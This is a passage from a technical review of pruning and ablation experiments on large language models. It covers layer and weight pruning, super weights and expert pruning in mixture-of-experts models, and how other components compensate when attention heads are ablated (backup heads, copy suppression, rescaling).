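If a fixed share of every model's layers adds little, larger models should have more such layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where layers stop adding or erasing features and mainly strengthen what is already in the residual stream.

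They estimate the effective depth in three ways. The first uses the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream, which is negative when the layer erases something and positive when it strengthens something. The effective depth is where the average turns from negative to positive. The other two apply the model's output matrix to the stream after every layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The second method takes the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the third takes the layer where the five most probable tokens begin to overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

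The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers, measured on GSM8K with the versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the first measure, the share is fairly stable, so the number of layers beyond this point rises from 7 in the smallest model to 17 in the largest. By the other two measures, the point comes much later and the share is slightly higher in larger models. Effective depth did not increase consistently on harder problems or in model versions trained for long reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that these versions reason better because they write more, not because they use more layers per token.

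Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can be unstable. For one small reasoning model, the KL measure gave an effective depth of 7% on GSM8K but 89% on harder competition problems. The stable share of effective layers also differs from the result of Muhtar and colleagues, who found a smaller share in deeper models. They used a different test and varied only the number of layers, whereas the Qwen models also differ in width.

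Layers beyond the effective depth may still be needed, because they can determine which token the model writes by strengthening the right answer. When Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1 7B in turn, almost every removal reduced the model's ability to benefit from long reasoning.

### Attention layers and MLP layers

Engineers can also remove only the attention or only the MLP from a layer. Earlier studies of models that write text found attention easier to remove. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) found that the MLP was easier to remove in models used for text retrieval. These models turn each query and document into a single vector, which a search engine compares with others, and they need their attention layers to gather information from the whole text into that vector.

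They pruned E5-Mistral, a retrieval model with 7.1 billion parameters, and measured how well it ranked documents on 13 datasets. For the "trained after pruning" column, they instead pruned the general-purpose Mistral 7B and then trained it for retrieval. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Removed | Pruned without retraining | Trained after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention layers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
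| 8 MLP layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention layers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 MLP layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Removing 16 attention layers from the finished retrieval model, without retraining it, almost destroyed retrieval, although these layers hold only about a tenth of the parameters. Removing 16 MLP layers did less damage, even though they hold four times as many parameters. But after training, a model without the 16 attention layers scored 53.7, only 2.4 points below the full model.

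### What multiple-choice scores can show

The scoring method can change which layers seem important. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, mainly the earliest layers mattered. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in score. The questions were the same, so the knowledge they require cannot explain the difference. Song and colleagues attribute it to the greater demands of writing, but some pruned models may also have given answers in a form the scoring program did not recognise.

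Two pruned models can have nearly the same multiple-choice score but differ greatly in how well they write answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Llama kept 90.3% of its multiple-choice performance after losing layers chosen by block influence, and 89.5% after losing its last layers. On written answers, it kept 63.4% and 36.6%, respectively. The largest difference was in summarisation, where the first model kept 75% of its score and the second kept 3%.

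Reporting scores as a percentage of the original also makes multiple-choice results look better than they are. Guessing would average about 32% on the seven tests in that paper, and the full Llama model averaged 64%, so a model that guessed every answer would keep half of the original score. The pruned Llama kept 90% of its original score but about 84% of its advantage over guessing. The difference is larger for Qwen, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 74% to 40%. It kept 55% of its original score but less than a third of its advantage over guessing.

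If a model's multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, stays stable after layers are removed, the remaining layers are enough to recognise the right option on that kind of question. The model may still be unable to produce the answer itself, and the removed layers may have done work that the test doesn't measure. Evidence that a smaller network can compute nearly the same function must therefore come from written answers and the loss on ordinary text, both of which got worse in these experiments while multiple-choice scores stayed stable.

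## Removal experiments on weights and experts

Engineers can remove a large share of a model with little harm if they remove individual weights instead of whole layers. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) set half the weights of Llama 2 70B to zero without retraining it, and the model's average score on seven tests went from 67.1% to 67.0%. Deleting the smallest weights instead lowered the average to 60.9%. The choice of what to remove matters even more in models that split their MLPs into experts. Qwen3 30B keeps nearly all its ability in mathematics after losing a well-chosen half of its experts, but loses that ability completely if the half is chosen at random.

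### Why small weights can matter

Size alone is a poor guide because a weight's effect also depends on the number it multiplies. Suppose an output is

y = 0.1·x₁ + 1·x₂,

where x₁ is usually about 50 and x₂ about 2. The smaller weight contributes 5 to the output and the larger one only 2. Large language models do have such inputs. In models with more than about six billion parameters, a few values in the residual stream are about 100 times as large as the typical one.

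Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore score the weight from input j to output i as

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of all the values that input j takes on a sample of text, the calibration text. They call the method Wanda. If the inputs in the example have norms of 50 and 2, the weights score 5 and 2, so Wanda would delete the larger weight. It compares only weights that feed the same output and deletes the same share of each group.

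Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, whereas *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) adjusts them. For a matrix W with inputs X, SparseGPT looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖WX − ŴX‖², so that the output stays close to the original. Suppose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Deleting the weight w on one of them causes a mean squared error of w². Adding ρw to the other weight cuts the error to (1 − ρ²)w², a reduction of 81% if ρ is 0.9. The deleted weight contributed to the output, but the other weight could replace most of its contribution because the two inputs carried similar information. If SparseGPT ignored these correlations, it would rank the weights in the same order as Wanda.

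### The cost of removing half the weights

The table shows average accuracy on the seven tests after half the weights were removed. The last column is for Wanda restricted to deleting exactly two of every four consecutive weights.

| Model | Full model | Smallest weights | SparseGPT | Wanda | Wanda, two of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.7% | 51.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.0% | 52.9% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
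| Llama 2 70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 64.1% |

The larger models lost less, and Frantar and Alistarh found the same pattern in the OPT family. In the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, deleting the smallest weights preserved accuracy only up to 10% of the weights, and deleting more than 30% ruined the model. SparseGPT could remove up to 60% with little loss.

Zeros scattered through a matrix do little to speed up a model on ordinary hardware. Graphics processors can use the two-of-four pattern to run faster, but it reduces accuracy more than scattered zeros do. Removing half the weights therefore does little harm to accuracy partly because they can be deleted anywhere.

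These models date from 2022 and 2023. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a model with the newer Llama 3.1 8B architecture. The resulting model averaged about 68% on eight tests after being retrained on 50 billion tokens, so the score doesn't show how much damage the removal itself did.

### Super weights

A model that can lose half its weights may still depend completely on one of them. Yu and colleagues discovered these "super weights" by looking for extreme spikes in a model's activations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment by setting the same weights to zero. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

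| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

OLMo 7B still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when it could no longer predict ordinary text. This is an extreme case of damage that doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores.

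In OLMo 1B, the same nine super weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 Wikipedia passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried. A weight that causes a spike has a large product with its input, so Wanda should give it a high score and keep it.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the matrices where super weights occur in five other models, with no effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal. However, they chose these weights by size rather than by activation spikes, so they may have missed the super weights. One of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, is closely related to the Llama 3 model that collapsed after three deletions. The result better supports a different conclusion, that even a model's largest weights can be dispensable.

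### How mixture-of-experts layers work

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for the current token and runs only the K experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

h(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is the output of expert k and the weights gₖ(x) come from a softmax over the K chosen scores. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give the example of Qwen3.5 122B, which runs 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. The experts hold 116 billion of its 122 billion parameters, and all of them must stay in memory. Removing experts therefore saves memory, but each token still passes through eight.

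When an expert is removed, the router selects the expert with the next-highest score. Suppose K is 2 and the three highest scores are 2, 1 and 0.5. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first is removed, the second and third run with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The experiment therefore tests how well other experts can replace the missing one, which is different from setting its output to zero.

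The simplest way to choose experts for removal is to count how often the router uses each one. REAP instead averages gₖ(x)‖fₖ(x)‖, the router weight times the size of the expert's output, over only the tokens that use the expert, so a rarely used expert with a large effect can be kept. Tseng and colleagues extend this to pairs of experts with HOPE. If two deleted experts each contributed 1 to the same token, HOPE's estimated loss is (1 + 1)² = 4, compared with 1² + 1² = 2 if they served different tokens. HOPE therefore tends to avoid deleting experts that contribute to the same tokens.

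### How many experts a model can lose

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could lose about half its experts and still match the full model. In one comparison, pruning raised its accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to between 58.5% and 61.7%. But the full model's 56.3% is low. Qwen 2.5 7B, which has far fewer parameters, scored 74% before its layers were removed in an experiment described above. The test conditions may have lowered the full gpt-oss model's score, which would make it easier to match.

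Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, kept every expert but removed half the neurons inside them. Their score, which resembles Wanda's, combines how strongly a neuron fires, how much weight the router gives its expert and the size of the neuron's output weights. Averaged over 13 tests, four of the six models kept 83–88% of their original performance, but GLM-4.7-Flash kept 66% and Qwen3 30B kept 61%. With a quarter of the neurons removed, all six kept 91–98%.

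The low figure for Qwen3 30B depends on how the experts to remove are chosen. With another rule for combining scores from different kinds of text, Zhou and colleagues got 44%, and when they used REAP to remove half the experts, the model kept 77%. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues removed half the experts from the same model, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 96.4% to 96.1%. But they selected the experts using solutions to mathematics problems and tested the model only on mathematics, whereas Zhou and colleagues tried to preserve performance on eleven kinds of text at once.

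The larger Qwen3 235B scored 97.6% on MATH-500 with all its experts and 94.7% after three-quarters of them were removed. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's output, then adjusted those experts to make up for the missing ones. Without the adjustment, the score was 91.9%. When they instead removed a random half of the experts, the score was 0.6%. The experts are therefore not interchangeable, even though most are unnecessary for this test.

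Models with a few large experts seem harder to prune. Mixtral has eight per layer, and removing two of them reduced its GSM8K score from 47.6% to 32.9%, even with the best method and adjusted weights.

### How calibration text and tests change the result

When Zhou and colleagues removed half of Qwen3 30B's neurons, the model's performance depended heavily on the calibration text. It scored 4.0% on the programming test MBPP when they used all eleven kinds of text, and 66.8% when they used only the five kinds that involve writing an answer. Many of the neurons removed in the first case were clearly useful for programming. Using only the five kinds also lowered the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, from just over 90% of the original model's to 80%.

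Which neurons are important depends on the form of the task as well as its subject. Zhou and colleagues compared the highest-scoring neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for written answers on similar material. On average, the two sets shared 35% of their neurons, compared with 61–67% for two samples of the same form. Pruning calibrated on multiple-choice questions may therefore remove neurons that the model needs for written answers.

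Even two samples of programming text can give very different results. Tseng and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in Qwen3.5 35B. When they counted use on programming exercises, the model scored 91.9% on GSM8K, almost the same as before the removal. When they counted it on records of AI agents repairing software, the model scored 15.4%. REAP was much less sensitive to the choice of text, with scores of 93.7% and 92.7%.

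An average over several tests can also hide large differences. The next table shows scores for Qwen3.5 35B after half its experts were removed, with programming exercises as the calibration text. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Test | Full model | HOPE | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| MMLU | 65.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.3% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
| Average of eight tests | 48.9% | 42.9% | 43.0% |

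The two averages are almost equal, but HOPE preserved more programming ability and REAP more general knowledge. Half the experts would appear to do nothing if the models were tested only on school mathematics.

### Rare knowledge

The main objection to these methods is that low-scoring weights may hold knowledge that a model seldom needs. Wanda's formula can give such weights low scores. Suppose two equal weights receive different inputs. The first input is 1 on each of 1,000 tokens, and the second is 20 on one token and zero on the rest. The input norms are about 31.6 and 20, so Wanda deletes the second weight first, although it contributes 20 times as much on the one token where it acts.

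The calibration text may also omit a subject or language entirely. Wanda and SparseGPT used 128 passages of web text. If one passage in 10,000 is in a particular language, a random sample of 128 has about a 1.3% chance of including any of it.

This concern predates large language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned image classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while getting disproportionately worse on unusual images and underrepresented groups.

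*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) extends the argument to language models. The name refers to parts of the genome that biologists once dismissed as useless. The paper proposes that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks, so deleting them does more harm as tasks get harder, and later training cannot fully undo the harm. It tests this by deleting the smallest weights and comparing the damage on tasks of graded difficulty.

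That design doesn't rule out two other explanations. First, deleting weights by size also removes small weights that multiply large inputs, which Wanda would keep because they matter on ordinary text. The damage may come from losing those weights rather than from losing stored rare knowledge. Second, hard tasks are easier to disrupt. If the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next one, a small disturbance can reverse their order, wherever the knowledge is stored.

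Recent results do suggest that performance on hard tasks drops first. In the table above, performance got much worse on programming but not on school mathematics, even though the calibration text was about programming. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed 62.5% of the experts from Qwen3 235B, using calibration text that matched the subject of each test. The model's score fell only from 97.6% to 96.1% on MATH-500, but from 66.7% to 56.2% on LiveCodeBench. However, the tests differ in more than difficulty, and small errors have more chances to spoil a long program.

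Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also have more direct evidence that rarely used parts matter. When they gave more weight to tokens that the router sends to seldom-used experts, Qwen3 235B's programming score rose from 43.0% to 52.0% at the same level of pruning, before any adjustment of the remaining experts. Some experts that seemed unimportant on average were therefore useful even within programming.

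The evidence on languages is more limited. Salim and colleagues used English text to choose which experts to prune, then tested the pruned model in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Performance held up in all seven under moderate pruning, but choosing experts with English text became less reliable as they removed more. All seven languages have plenty of written text, so the tests provide little evidence about languages that are rare in training data.

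Tseng and colleagues tested their pruned models on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. The results are weak evidence about whether pruning removes rare facts, because the full Qwen3.5 35B scored only 0.35% and its score could hardly fall. After HOPE removed half the experts, the score rose to 10.2%, probably because the pruned model gave more answers in a form that the scoring program accepted. The pruned models that lost memorised passages while improving on Wikipedia text are better evidence that rare material can disappear unnoticed, though exact recitation is easier to disrupt than knowledge of a fact.

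### How to tell unused weights from rarely used ones

A better test would delete low-scoring weights and measure the loss separately on many kinds of text, including rare languages and specialist subjects. Researchers could also test the model on facts grouped by how often they occur in the training data, which they can count if the training text is public. The loss should stay the same on every kind of text if the deleted weights were unused, but rise sharply on a few kinds and hardly at all on the others if the weights were rarely used.

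Any damage to the model might still erase rare facts first. As a control, researchers could delete random weights from another copy of the model until its loss on common text had risen by the same amount. If both copies lost the same share of rare facts, the low-scoring weights would have no special role in storing them.

Restoring deleted weights would give stronger evidence. If the pruned model could no longer translate a rare language, researchers could score the deleted weights again on text in that language, return the highest-scoring ones to their original values and test the model on new sentences without retraining it. If translation recovered much more than after restoring the same number of randomly chosen deleted weights, the model had been using the high-scoring ones for that language. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they recovered Qwen3's programming ability by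 using new calibration text, but they selected a whole new set of neurons, so they could not tell which ones restored the ability.

No finite set of texts can prove that a weight is never used. Researchers could reduce the risk of deleting a useful weight by recording each weight's largest contribution on any token, instead of a score that adds up its contributions over the whole sample. A weight whose largest contribution is close to zero on a very broad sample is much safer to delete than one with a low Wanda score on 128 web passages.

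## Measuring whether other components compensate for a removal

When removing a component barely changes performance, the component may have done nothing, or others may have compensated for its loss. Researchers can test which happened by comparing the component's direct contribution, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with how far that logit falls when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is compensation, also called self-repair. For an inactive head, both quantities are close to zero.

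This comparison covers only a component's direct effect on the output. A head that supplies information to later heads can have a direct effect near zero and still be essential.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation while tracing GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI, the task of supplying the right one of two names. To check for heads they had missed, they ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. That name's lead over the other fell by only 5%, and eight other heads now supplied much of it. Before the ablation, four of these backup heads had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes it more robust to missing parts.

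The next study contradicted that guess. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared the damage from ablating each layer with the damage from losing only its direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage, although it should do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

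In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs lowered the logit of the favoured token in the intact model, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was ablated. When the researchers ablated middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two responses with a toy model whose output is y = x + f. If f always erases x, then f = −x and the output is zero with or without x. If f is a backup, it is zero while x is intact and takes x's original value when x is missing, so the output always equals that value. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case. A smaller, pruned network could drop both x and f if f is an eraser, but would have to keep one of them if f is a backup.

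### Why removing a signal reduces its suppression

The erasers in real models have their own uses, though. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them does in GPT-2 small. It is a head that Wang and colleagues had listed as a negative name mover. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On ordinary text, this suppression improves the model's predictions.

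In the name task, the head lowers the logit of the right name because the name movers are predicting it. Without the name movers, the head lowers that logit less. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the compensation. The name movers' output also makes the backup heads attend less to the name, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit.

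### Compensation on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found compensation for many heads in late layers. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

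Some of this compensation comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, without any response from a head or MLP. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Suppose one head supplies 0.5 of the right token's logit of 15, and removing that head raises the scaling factor by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

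A few neurons also accounted for much of the compensation. The last MLP in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, and the one that compensated most for one head often offset at least a tenth of that head's contribution. Many such neurons had been counteracting the head before the ablation. The neurons that compensated varied by prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation.

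### An account of what happens to a lost contribution

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combined these mechanisms in one equation. They again used the name task and measured the lead of the right name over the repeated one, in logits:

H = D − R − B − N

- H is the output harm, the amount by which the lead falls.
- D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
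- R is the released suppression, the amount by which copy-suppressing heads subtract less than before.
- B is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLPs.
- N is the effect of the final rescaling.

The equation holds by definition, because the lead is a sum of contributions. It shows how much of the damage each part of the model offsets.

When the researchers ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the right name, the right name's lead over the wrong one ended up 0.97 logits higher than it would have been if nothing else had changed. The suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by subtracting less from the lead, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they had little suppression left to release. When the researchers ablated twenty or more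 heads, the other heads and MLPs contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads did. At the largest ablations tested, the right name still led on average, but the wrong name would have led without compensation.

### Compensation in larger models

In the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models compensated less. This contradicts the common intuition that large models have more spare parts and should therefore compensate better. Ablating ten heads removes a different amount of direct contribution from each model, so they compared models at the same loss, 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss and ended with a lead about 0.05 logits larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

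A second experiment used new prompts and a larger loss of about 0.8 logits. Values in the table are in logits, and negative harm means the lead grew.

| Parameters | Lost contribution | Released suppression | Other heads and MLPs | Rescaling | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
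| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated fully, while the three larger ones left 54–68% of the loss uncompensated. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to larger models having less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads subtracted 1.1 logits, a quarter of the lead, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the largest model. The researchers suggest that small models build up too large a lead in the middle layers and then correct it, whereas large models form the answer more directly. But the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters compensated fully with almost no released suppression, so the amount of suppression cannot explain the whole trend.

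The larger models still had working backups. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads of the largest model at their original outputs, harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. These heads had prevented about 0.30 logits of harm, but the net contribution of all the remaining attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, had changed by only 0.07. Other heads may have partly offset the backups by changing in the opposite direction, but the researchers have not tested this.

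If a component that compensates for a removal is prevented from doing so, others can compensate in its place. In the one-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. Holding that head at its original output raised harm by only 0.10 logits. When the researchers also held the two suppressing heads fixed, harm reached 0.82 logits, slightly more than the removed contribution.

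Compensation also declined with model size when they rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits, a common way to compress a model. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output was 55% in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, and in the OPT family it was 41% with 125 million parameters and 98% with 6.7 billion. When they pruned half of all heads, compensation declined with size only if the removed half included unusually many retrieval heads. It stayed near zero for random halves, with no steady trend.

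All this evidence comes from one task that uses template sentences. The size comparisons use models of at most 12 billion parameters, from model families released in 2022 and 2023, with only one trained model of each size. The error ranges cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but one model can't show a trend with size.

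The result need not conflict with the weight-pruning experiments, in which larger Llama 2 models lost less accuracy when half their weights were removed. Those experiments measured only the final loss of accuracy, not how much the remaining weights compensated. Pruning half the weights may remove less of the useful computation in a large model. If the Pythia trend holds more generally, large models tolerate pruning for this reason rather than because they compensate better.

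### Whether the compensating parts respond or were already active

An ordinary ablation compares only the model with the component and the model without it, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from a part that always responds in proportion to the signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the conditions in between. They had four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for 53–57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one.

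The researchers paired each statement with a version that had the opposite truth value and set these core neurons to values between and beyond their activations on the two versions. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, the value at dose λ is

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. Suppose the neuron's original activation is 6 and the partner's is 2, so that a(λ) = 4 + 2λ. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, which would push it well past the value for the opposite answer rather than just remove the signal.

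At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the verdict. These parts were single neurons or other fixed directions in which heads and MLPs write. A backup that switches on after a failure should contribute the same amount until the signal is mostly gone and then rise. Instead, most contributions E came close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose and γ is the slope. For one neuron in Mistral 7B, the line on true statements was about −0.40 − 0.40λ. In the intact model, the neuron lowered the lead by 0.80 logits. With the signal removed, it lowered the lead by 0.40. An ablation study would count the difference as 0.40 logits of compensation, but the neuron was only opposing the answer less strongly.

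Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and the other 16 passed the signal on. A slope's strength could be partly predicted from the weights alone, by how well the core neuron's output lined up with the later component's input weights (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the view that the connection exists before any ablation.

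The researchers chose the 68 directions from candidates whose output promotes or suppresses words like "true" and "false", so they are not a random sample of the model. The straight line is also only an approximation. It predicted the responses at doses left out of the fit fairly well, but a slightly curved line did better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The evidence is therefore strong for a gradual response within the normal range of activations, but weaker for an exactly linear one.

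Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small by varying the signal of two name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five of the seven were backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two other backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

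### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup may be invisible to every test that leaves the main component in place. The OR gate to which Heimersheim and Nanda compare duplicated heads can be written as

y = a + b − ab,

where a and b are 1 when active and 0 when ablated. If a is active, neither ablating b nor changing it slightly affects the output, because the slope with respect to b is 1 − a = 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove in general that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model.

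Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components. A candidate scores highly if its ablation has a larger effect the second time. They tested the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Ablating heads one at a time gave 0.60, the best of the other methods that left the name movers in place gave 0.67, and the new method gave 0.94.

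The ranking was specific to the heads removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The top-ranked heads also did some of the compensating. After the name movers were removed, holding the top eight at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups.

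The score requires choosing the main components first, which works best where the circuit is already known. In tests on several kinds of heads, the score agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score alone also doesn't distinguish a backup that was inactive before the removal from one that was already doing part of the job.

### Where the accounts agree and clash

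Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues say that the compensating parts were active all along. Their measurements differ less than their descriptions do. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the known backup heads together added 0.57 logits to the lead before the removal and 1.68 after it. The response also grew gradually as they removed one, two and then three name movers, much as we would expect if the connection had been active all along.

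Those figures also show that not all compensation comes from parts that had opposed the answer. A head is a "counterweight" if it has a negative slope, meaning that its contribution rises as the main signal weakens, whether or not it opposed the answer before. The copy-suppressing head does work against the right name in the intact model, but the backup heads, taken together, were already helping and began to help more.

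Rushing and Nanda note that, on more varied text, backup heads sometimes move names even when the main name movers are intact. This may answer a puzzle that McGrath and colleagues raised, that protection against damage that never occurs in normal use would waste parameters. A head that does useful work on other text can provide the protection without extra parameters.

The accounts differ more clearly on how the signal reaches the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues traced it from the name movers' output to the backup heads' attention. But when Gupta and colleagues hid only the retrieval heads' direct output from the backup heads in Pythia, the backup heads barely responded. They did respond when Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads for the whole model, so the signal probably passes through other components. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

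Estimates of the role of rescaling also differ. Rushing and Nanda estimate it at around 30% of a head's contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it. The first estimate comes from individual heads on the tokens where they contribute most, and the second from neurons whose signal the researchers reversed. Reversing a signal may not shorten the residual stream the way removing it does. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backups became easier to identify, with the AUC rising to 0.98, so rescaling does not create the backup response in GPT-2 small.

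Components often oppose each other even without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

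If two such layers write vectors of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. That is far less than the 70% restored in Chinchilla, so this cancellation can explain only part of the compensation. It was also absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads.

### Removing several components together

In Gong and colleagues' version of the test, removing all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. But removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate removals added up. Adding up the heads' individual scores would therefore underestimate the damage from removing all eleven by about half.

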